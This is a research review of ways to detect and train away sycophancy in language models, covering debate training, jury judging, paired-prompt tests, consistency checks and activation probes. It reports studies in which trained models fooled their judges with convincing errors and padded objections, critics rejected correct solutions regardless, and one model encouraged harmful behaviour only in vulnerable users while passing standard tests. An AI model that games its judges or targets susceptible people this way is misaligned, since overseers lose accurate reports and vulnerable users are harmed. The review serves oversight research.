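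One commenter on the post objected that this isn't really debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer and doesn't have to beat it. The researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. Their result shows the value of a good second opinion, but it doesn't test whether competition makes models honest. The judges also didn't state a view beforehand, so the experiment measures how well they catch wrong answers rather than pandering. A second opinion from a copy of the same model would be less useful if training had taught both copies to please the same judge.

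### Debaters who give in to each other

A critic that is allowed to agree can agree too easily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, by Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), studied this in models that can change their answers while discussing a question. A model should keep a correct answer when the others disagree, but a sycophantic one gives it up to preserve harmony.

The researchers looked at cases where the models disagreed at first and at least one had the right answer. When two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B discussed commonsense questions with no judge, 86% of these cases failed to end in agreement on the right answer. The pair's overall accuracy was 83.7%, slightly below the 85.0% the model achieved alone. Not all of the 86% is sycophancy, because the figure includes cases where the two kept disagreeing, and two models that settled every dispute by tossing a coin would fail half the time.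 But more sycophantic debaters failed more often. When the researchers varied the models' instructions, groups did worst if every member was told to seek harmony, and best if they combined agreeable members with independent ones.

Assigning debaters opposite answers that they must defend to the end keeps them from giving in, but it also means one of them has to argue for something false. Elasky and colleagues' critics could choose which side to take, and when they were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one. When this happens, the judge hears two models recommend the same wrong answer, and a judge who already believed it has even less reason to doubt it.

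## Does debate still work when models are trained to win over the judge?

In most of these experiments, researchers took finished models and told them to argue. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. This is a harder test of debate, because training makes a model more likely to do whatever the judge rewards, including things the judge rewards by mistake.

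### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and makes ordinary mistakes on 39%. The remaining 1% of its answers are wrong but phrased in a way the judge finds especially convincing. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the ordinary mistakes and 95% of the convincing mistakes. The table applies the earlier formula for the ideal result of RLHF, with the judge's approval rate as the reward. A smaller β means training optimizes more strongly for approval.

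| β | Answers the judge approves | Correct answers | Judge's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 60% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 93% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 75% | 61% |
| 0.03 | 91% | 29% | 27% |

A little training to win over the judge helps because it removes ordinary mistakes. More training favors mistakes that convince the judge, which were at first too rare to affect the judge's accuracy. Developers who saw only the approval rate would think the model was still improving.

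A critic could prevent this by exposing the convincing mistakes. If its objections cut the judge's approval of those mistakes from 95% to below 80%, correct answers would again earn the most reward. But the critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge, so training may teach it to mislead the judge too.

A model could learn to exploit the weaknesses of people who judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using the tactic, and those who did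 chose that side less often than those who didn't (48% versus 63%).

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six model judges, so a typical attempt might have less effect. They also told the models which tactics to use and didn't test whether models would learn them through training.

A more capable judge may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reason before answering learned to score well by producing deceptive outputs. Those outputs also did well on a widely used benchmark judged by a different model. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a similar problem arises when a model is trained on its own verdicts without reference answers to check against.

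### A trained debate about mathematics

Earlier research showed that training could make debates more useful to a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a reading task with two possible answers and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. That design can't show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind using competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model started slightly below that level but soon rose above it.

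They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

- **Judge alone:** the model wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct.
- **Debate:** a second copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge decided. The proposer's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the rest. Both roles trained the same model.
- **True correctness:** a program compared the final answer with the known one. This served as an approximate upper limit.

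The researchers used the known answers to measure the other two methods, but not to train with them. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth during training. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

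TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation is 0.52. If the model learns to make its mistakes more convincing and the judge accepts 25 of the wrong ones instead of 10, approvals rise from 70 to 85 while the correlation falls to 0.03.

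Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained with the judge alone. The reward kept rising, but the correlation fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The model learned to write commentary that looked like the judge's or the critic's, and the judge's own written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the correlation held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

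The highest accuracy on problems held back from training was 0.7263 with the judge alone, 0.7474 with debate and 0.7730 with true correctness. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

The absolute gain is only about two percentage points, based on three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with true correctness. The stability matters more in practice. Without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they could easily train past that point. Comparing peak accuracies therefore favors the judge-only method, because it assumes developers would stop training at the peak.

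Learning to convince the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the gap in reward between familiar and new problems grew a lot when the reward was true correctness, but only a little with the judge-only method. They suggest that a judge makes the same errors on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick that fools the judge on a few questions and use it on many others.

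### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for longer text by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every debate. Accuracy collapsed, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without restrictions on the players probably teaches them to exploit the judge.

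Even with the limits, the critic wasn't honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for getting them rejected, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over wording. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the known answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

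Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the model's first answer. They care about the critic's behavior mainly for its effect on that answer. People in earlier experiments read the debates, whereas someone using the finished model would see one answer and no objections. Debate training might give them fewer wrong answers, but it wouldn't help them recognize the ones that remain.

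A weaker judge benefits from a longer exchange. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge-only method then did worst. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The stronger judge gained nothing from the extra round. The weak judge's debaters also bluffed and used emphatic language, so the higher accuracy didn't come from either debater behaving better.

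Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and saw more exploitation. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems. The model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were, and the weaker judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

The proposer's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because training can still favor correct solutions if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic becomes so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge then wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward.

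Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to how capable the models were at the start. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the easier problems, so they think Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticizing solutions. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty of the problems. The critic's word limit could also explain much of the difference, since Kenton and colleagues' own critics took over without it.

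It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that weren't trained alongside the proposer did no better than the judge alone. They also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026), in which adding a critic made answers more accurate but optimizing the critic added little. That experiment imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, which can't produce tricks the original model would almost never try.

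### Judges with opinions of their own

None of these judges had a belief that the model could pander to. Flash Lite made mistakes, but it did not favor any particular answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested whether debate stops a model from exploiting a judge's errors in general, but did not test pandering to a judge's beliefs. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, and even a weak judge can check some of the steps. On subjective questions, they expect judges to find it harder to tell sycophantic arguments from sound ones.

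If the critic couldn't refute the judge's false beliefs often enough, the proposer would get more reward by confirming them, as in the earlier example of a biased judge. Training would then make the proposer more sycophantic. Researchers could test this by giving the judge a false belief about some problems and checking whether the trained proposer starts to repeat it.

Success is hard to measure without known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using the judgments of a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss errors that both judges share, and a trained model's answers might fool the stronger judge too.

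### Arguments too tangled to check

Debate could also fail with an unbiased judge. In the original theory, debaters break a hard question into smaller claims until they reach one that a person can check. The critic must pick out the false claim. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so difficult that the critic can't find the false one, even when both debaters know that one exists. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments.

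Suppose a model argues that a large program is safe by making hundreds of claims about its parts. The critic may know that the program crashes but be unable to say which part is responsible. The judge then has no error to check, and the dishonest argument wins.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the error:

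1. The *prover* gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue in the same way with that claim, until they reach a question that a person can settle.

If neither side can find the flaw in a tangled argument, the estimator can still win by giving many of the argument's claims low probabilities, because the prover can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average with about as much computation as the dishonest prover uses.

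An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be true, its conclusion has a probability of 90% when each step has a probability of 99.9%, but only 37% when each has a probability of 99%. Few people could tell 99% from 99.9%, so the procedure rejects such an argument even when it is correct. The prover has to find a more stable one, such as a set of tests that together support the conclusion even if some are unreliable. A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.

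*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another design in which the critic doesn't have to find the false claim. The critic only needs to understand the argument well enough to choose claims that strongly affect the conclusion. There is little evidence yet on how such designs behave in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with trained language models and examined how its incentives can go wrong even when the rewards follow the theory.

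### Juries for judges who share a blind spot

Prover-estimator debate also treats human judgment as correct on the smallest questions. If people are consistently wrong about one of these questions, a debater can steer the argument to it. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute raises this problem in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) and proposes replacing the single judge with a jury.

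A jury helps when its members make different mistakes. If each of five jurors independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong only 16% of the time. But if an argument has a 70% chance of fooling each juror, it will fool a majority 84% of the time. Voudouris warns that voting can amplify errors in this way when jurors share a bias.

Training makes the second case more likely than an ordinary test would suggest. Compared with a single judge, a jury rewards a model less for arguments that fool a minority of jurors and more for arguments that fool most of them, so a model trained to win has more reason to look for shared weaknesses. Carro and colleagues found that larger panels of identical model judges didn't correct a false belief that most of them held, even though the debaters hadn't been trained to exploit it. Developers would therefore need jurors who disagree about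 the question, because five people who share a mistaken belief reward a model for pandering to it more reliably than one person does.

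## Can the overseer catch pandering by changing the view it states?

Debates and juries work only if somebody can say what is wrong with an answer. An overseer who can't do that can still ask the question again with a different opinion attached and see whether the answer changes to match. Some Reddit users did this informally by pretending to be someone else. The *paired-prompt test* does it systematically. It needs no ground truth because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

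### The four versions of a question

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a landlord may keep the deposit because of a repainted wall. A tester asks a model the question many times in four versions, each time in a new conversation. The percentages here are invented.

| Version | Added sentence | Model answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| No view | None | 50% |
| View for | "I think the answer is yes." | 60% |
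| View against | "I think the answer is no." | 42% |
| Someone else's view | "A friend thinks the answer is yes." | 54% |

As in the counterfactual definition, the shift is the rate with the tenant's view minus the rate with no view: 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points.

Including the opposing view guards against a false alarm. If any extra sentence made the model more likely to say yes, both opinions would raise the figure, but here they move it in opposite directions. Attributing the view to a friend separates the influence of the opinion from the influence of the person asking. In this example, four of the ten points appear whoever holds the view, and six appear only when the tenant holds it. Real models show a similar difference. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found more sycophancy towards first-person opinions than towards the same opinions in the third person, by an average of 13.6%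 across seven models.

### How often to ask

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the tester must ask often enough to tell a real shift from chance. For two versions with agreement rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of questions per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the tester needs

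7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

questions per version. A rise from 50% to 90% takes only about 17, so crude pandering shows up quickly.

Testers can need fewer questions if they use the same ones in both versions, because they can concentrate on the answers that change. If 20% of answers move towards the stated view and 10% move away from it, about 235 questions are enough. Testers who can see the model's probabilities can also measure movement too small to change an answer. Hassani and colleagues measure it with a "belief push", which is the model's preference for the agreeing option when the user states a belief, minus its preference for that option when the user doesn't.

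The test measures a tendency across many questions, so it can't show what caused a particular answer. The tenant can learn more by asking their own question repeatedly, with and without stating their view. If the model answers yes 95% of the time with the view and 5% of the time without it, the view almost certainly caused any given yes that followed it. This explains only why the model answered yes, and the answer could still be correct.

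### The test on a large scale

Real users often hint at their views, and models often reply with "possibly" instead of yes or no. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, therefore measured degrees of support. They took 349 factual claims, such as one about social media making teenagers anxious, and had models write 32 messages about each, ranging from skeptical to convinced. Other models answered the messages. Judge models then estimated how probable each message and each reply made the claim sound, and the researchers fitted a line for each claim:

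log-odds in the reply = a + b × log-odds in the message

The Pander Score is the average b multiplied by 100. At 0, replies don't shift with the user's attitude, and at 20 they shift a fifth as far as that attitude does.

Among developers' leading models in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored lowest at 1 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest at 28. If GLM-5.2 gives a claim a 50% probability when the user is undecided, a score of 28 means it gives about 40% when the user puts the claim at 20%, and about 60% when the user puts it at 80%.

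All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, such as when a doctor who wrongly thinks a patient is in no danger asks for a report supporting discharge. On these tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and GLM-5.2 scored 70. A model can complete the task and still correct the assumption, as Fable did when it wrote a requested health sign but changed an exaggerated figure.

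In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, though the ranking of models hardly changed. A score of 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model never panders in conversation, but the gap between 1 and 28 still suggests that one model panders more than the other.

### Contradictions as evidence of error

Paired prompts are a kind of *consistency check*, a test that looks for answers that can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these checks for models whose decisions people can no longer judge. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions and that GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added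 a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

A weak chess player can see that if an engine gives opposing evaluations of two equivalent positions, one must be wrong. Consistent evaluations prove much less, because the engine can be wrong about both positions in the same way.

The main objection to the paired-prompt test is that a person's opinion can be evidence, so a model may have good reason to change its answer when the stated opinion changes. The test therefore lacks a rule as strict as the one in chess that equivalent positions have equal value.

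### Comparing the shift with a rational one

Researchers can answer the objection by working out how far the model ought to move. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a software fault is in the database, and an engineer then says that it is. Engineers like this one blame the database in 60% of cases where it is at fault and in 30% of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability should be

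(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 57%

If the model starts at 40% and the overseer's opinion justifies doubling the odds, the model should move to about 57%. If it moves to 80% instead, it has multiplied the odds by six. About 17 points of that increase are justified, and the other 23 are pandering.

An overseer rarely knows figures like the 60% and 30%. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) get such figures from the model itself, so their method also works on questions without a ground truth. They asked models how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether customs were acceptable in particular countries. For each question they supplied a piece of evidence, asked the model how likely that evidence would be if each answer were correct, and calculated what the model's final probability should have been.

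They also either left a prediction unattributed or attributed it to a named third person or to the user. The table shows, in log-odds, how far each opinion moved three of the models.

| Model | Third person's view, compared with no view | User's view, compared with third person's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | −0.08 | 0.62 |

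Starting from 50%, a shift of 0.07 adds less than 2 percentage points and a shift of 0.62 adds 15. In a test without the third person, GPT-4o mini and Llama would have looked about equally sycophantic. The comparison suggests that GPT-4o mini mostly responds to anyone's opinion, while Llama responds to the user's in particular.

The rational benchmark has weaknesses. Atwell and colleagues calculate it from the supplied evidence alone, so a model that sensibly gives the user's opinion some weight can appear less rational. Relying on the model's own estimates can also hide pandering, because a model that considers users almost infallible is consistent when it defers to them. When models had adjusted too little to the evidence, stating the user's view sometimes reduced their error, but for a bad reason.

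Shapira and colleagues count only the excess weight given to a claim as sycophancy. They tested newer models by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models adopted the answer most often when it was attributed to a professor or textbook, less often when it was attributed to the user, and least often when it was attributed to an unnamed friend. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the one the more credible source backed.

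The researchers also told the models that only a private grader would see the answer and that the user could never respond to it. The user's false belief still shifted the answers about as much as before. The models understood the arrangement, since they answered questions about it and used it correctly in a side task. This is evidence that the models weren't deliberately performing for the user, but they could still have a habit of agreeing, acquired in training, that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

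A small shift can be a bad sign if the model ignores everybody. For questions that models had first answered wrongly, Shapira and colleagues had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Across all the questions in the study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks far better on an ordinary paired-prompt test, but it also rejected most correct suggestions. Telling models to resist the user's opinions also made them less responsive to credible sources. The test therefore also needs a version in which the model should change its answer.

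### Asking the model to reconsider

An overseer with no view to vary may ask the model whether it is sure. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, studied this kind of follow-up because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often receive feedback along the way. Six models from 2024 and 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated.

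Asking "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed 4–11% of the answers and lowered average accuracy from 60.4% to 58.6%. When the user said the model was wrong and asserted the opposite, 15.5–34% changed. The user always contradicted the model, so the objection carried no information about the review. An overseer can't tell from the change alone whether the model corrected a mistake or gave up a right answer.

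According to Jittham, 19.4% of all answers went from right to wrong when the models were contradicted, and about 6% went from wrong to right. Those figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3, so one of the results must be wrong. Either way, an overseer could not treat a changed answer as a sign that the first answer had been wrong. If the first figures are right, about 76% of the abandoned answers had been correct. If the smaller fall is right, the share was about 62%, close to the models' ordinary accuracy.

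Jittham's results for individual models are also uncertain. By the paper's calculation, reliably detecting an effect about as large as a rise from 50% to 60% would take 393 reviews per condition, nearly twice as many as the study used.

### What repeated checks can establish

Asking more follow-up questions might expose a false claim, since it should eventually fail one of them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when this is true. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the replies. In their version, the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

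Each check needs a known upper limit, q, on the chance that a false claim passes it. This limit has to hold however the model answers and whatever happened earlier in the conversation. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q, and a failed check ends the review. If the person accepts the claim only once the evidence reaches 20, they will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements. The organizer draws a requirement at random and checks it against the records, so a faulty schedule has at least a 1% chance of failing. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, then

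q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

and the evidence reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. Every check also gives the organizer another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Some problems allow much stronger checks. A random test of a matrix multiplication exposes a wrong result at least half the time, so a wrong result survives five correctly performed tests at most 1 time in 32.

Neither asking "Are you sure?" nor changing the stated view has such a limit. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it whatever the user believes. If it does, q is 1 for that claim, and passed checks add no evidence, however many there are.

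Assuming that checks fail independently can make repeated checking look more effective than it is. Suppose each check misses 40% of false claims. If the checks were independent, five of them would together miss 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But suppose 30% of false claims come from a misconception that gets through every check, and each check independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each check still misses 40% overall, but five checks together miss about 30%, and almost all of those are claims that no check can catch. Zhang and colleagues' earlier version of the theory assumed independent rounds. The new version instead requires q to hold after every possible conversation, which rules out this mistake.

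Evidence from a model can agree with the overseer's opinion because that opinion shaped it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze a person who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. The person reasons perfectly but treats the examples as independent evidence. On average, the conversation doesn't change how likely they are to choose each hypothesis, because the examples only reflect what they had already guessed.

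Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questioned another without any checks of known strength. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graduate-level science questions, 93.5% of the answers it accepted without changes were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. With another pair of models on the same exam, the questioner accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Surviving questioning can therefore be good evidence that an answer is right or no evidence at all, and an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which.

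### Pandering that the test misses

A paired-prompt test also fails if the model can infer the overseer's opinion when given the version meant to omit it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave two models records of users' earlier conversations. The records alone made no significant difference to how closely the models' answers mirrored users' politics. But when a record let a model infer the user's politics very accurately, the model's answers mirrored them more closely, by a quarter to half a point on the rating scale.

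Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a description of the user placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it. So a tester who removes only the sentence stating the opinion may leave much of the pressure to agree in place. The version of the question without a stated view needs a fresh conversation with the model's memory of the user switched off.

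Even a clean comparison can miss a model that panders to only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, and the descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and gave the rest appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard sycophancy tests.

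Pandering to a small share of users is hard to detect from the average shift. If a model shifts its answers by 50 percentage points for 2% of users and not at all for the others, the average shift is one point. By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 questions per version.

Testers can check whether pandering depends on who the user is by varying who the user appears to be as well as what they believe. An overseer could test with their own profile, which would include whatever makes the model treat them differently, but it may also reveal their opinions. It would be better to compare invented profiles that share a vulnerability but imply opposite views, although the tester has to guess which vulnerabilities matter.

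### Training on the check

If a stated opinion shouldn't change an answer, developers can train a model to keep its answer the same. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways to do this without labeled correct answers. *Bias-augmented consistency training* takes the model's reply to a prompt and trains the model to give that same reply when the prompt includes an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. *Activation consistency training* trains the model's internal activations to match those it has without the cue. Bias-augmented training gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Activation training had almost no effect on how often models refused harmless requests.

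This training can't correct a mistake that the model makes without a cue, because the target is the model's own clean answer. It could also teach the model to ignore useful opinions if the developers wrongly treat them as irrelevant. Shapira and colleagues' results support this concern, although they tested instructions and changes to the models' internals, not consistency training.

Once a developer has trained a model on paired prompts, a good score on similar prompts shows mainly that the training worked on those prompts, and is weaker evidence about other ways of pandering. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 1 in conversation and 19 on assigned tasks, though only the form of the request changed. Williams and colleagues found a more worrying gap when they mixed standard safety data into their model's training. Its scores on safety tests improved, but its harmful behavior towards susceptible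 users hardly decreased.

The check can still be useful if the developer keeps some kinds of prompt out of training. New wordings of "I think the answer is yes" would be too similar to the training prompts. Better candidates are prompts where the user only implies an opinion, long conversations, tasks built on a false assumption, and cases where a credible source corrects the model and it should change its answer. A good result on these is weaker evidence if the model can recognize them as a test.

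## Can probes read what the model believes about its user?

Paired prompts reveal pandering only in the situations a tester thinks to try. Researchers who can see inside a model can also examine its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. These may show what the model has inferred about its user.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one that detects whether a user wants reassurance, researchers would

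1. collect several thousand messages and label each by whether its author wanted reassurance;
2. run the messages through the model and record the activations at one of its layers, the successive stages of its computation;
3. fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations;
4. test the classifier on messages they had held back.

Most probes are linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define a direction, and the further a message's activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts that the user wants reassurance.

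The usual measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three messages from people who want reassurance score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other messages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The reassurance message has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activations while it writes:

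steered activations = original activations + α × direction

If the probe has found something the model uses, stronger steering (a larger α) should change the answer in the expected way. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested this by steering pairs of answers in opposite directions and having a separate model judge which was which. The judge saw each pair in random order and also compared unsteered answers as a control. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, stronger steering made the judge more accurate.

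The direction that best predicts a property may not be the best one for steering. Suppose one activation is higher when users want reassurance but also rises with message length, while a second activation depends only on length. Subtracting some of the second from the first removes the effect of length. If the first differs by one standard deviation between users who want reassurance and users who don't, and the two activations have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. But steering along the combined direction would also change the second activation, which is unrelated to reassurance.

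*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this gap between probing and steering directions in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better along directions closer to the plain difference between the two groups' average activations. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examines conflicting instructions, steering along the direction that best separated cases raised the rate of the intended behavior only from 13% to 16%, while another direction raised it to 53%. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a property.

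### Reading the user instead of the answer

Probes appeal to a weaker overseer because a model that tailors its answer to what someone wants must represent what that person wants. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues similarly that a system would struggle to keep up a sophisticated deception without knowing what its listener believes. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator also depends on predicting what people will conclude.

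Overseers usually know which answer they were hoping for, even if they don't know whether it is right. They could therefore check a probe's reading of their wishes without expertise in the subject.

This would not catch every kind of pandering. A model that agrees out of habit, as Shapira and colleagues' models may have done, has to represent the user's opinion, but it doesn't have to represent the user's wish to hear that opinion confirmed.

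In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read an open-source chatbot's inferences about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the readings on a dashboard beside the conversation and let users change them. In a small study, users appreciated the dashboard, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. This suggests that people without technical training can use such readings. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether users caught more wrong answers, and none of the four attributes describes what a user wants to hear.

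### A decoder that answers questions about the user

A probe reads only the property its makers chose. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a laboratory that develops tools for examining AI systems, instead trained a *decoder*. This is a second language model that receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Someone can ask it, for instance, what nationality the first model assigns to the user.

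They wanted the decoder to report what the model had inferred, even when the inference was wrong, so they labeled their training examples with *revealed beliefs*, the beliefs about a user that a model's answers imply. For example, a model that recommends wearing a dress to a friend's wedding reveals a belief that the user is a woman.

To create the examples, the researchers wrote hidden instructions that revealed a fact about the user, such as how often the user exercises. They then asked a question whose answer should depend on that fact, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only cases where the answer showed the intended belief, which left 78,964 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The decoder began as a copy of the model it was reading. It received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't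 read the hidden instructions directly.

The decoder also worked on kinds of facts that were missing from its training. In real conversations, it identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time for the smaller Llama, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. For an overseer worried about pandering, the revealed belief is a more useful target than the user's true gender, because a model panders to what it infers the overseer wants, even if the inference is mistaken.

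With the larger Llama, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, no better than tossing a coin between "man" and "woman". Llama itself answered correctly 26% of the time when asked an open question and only 6% when asked a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models are little evidence for a trend. The larger model may also have declined to guess because gender is a sensitive subject, and asking often worked well for other attributes.

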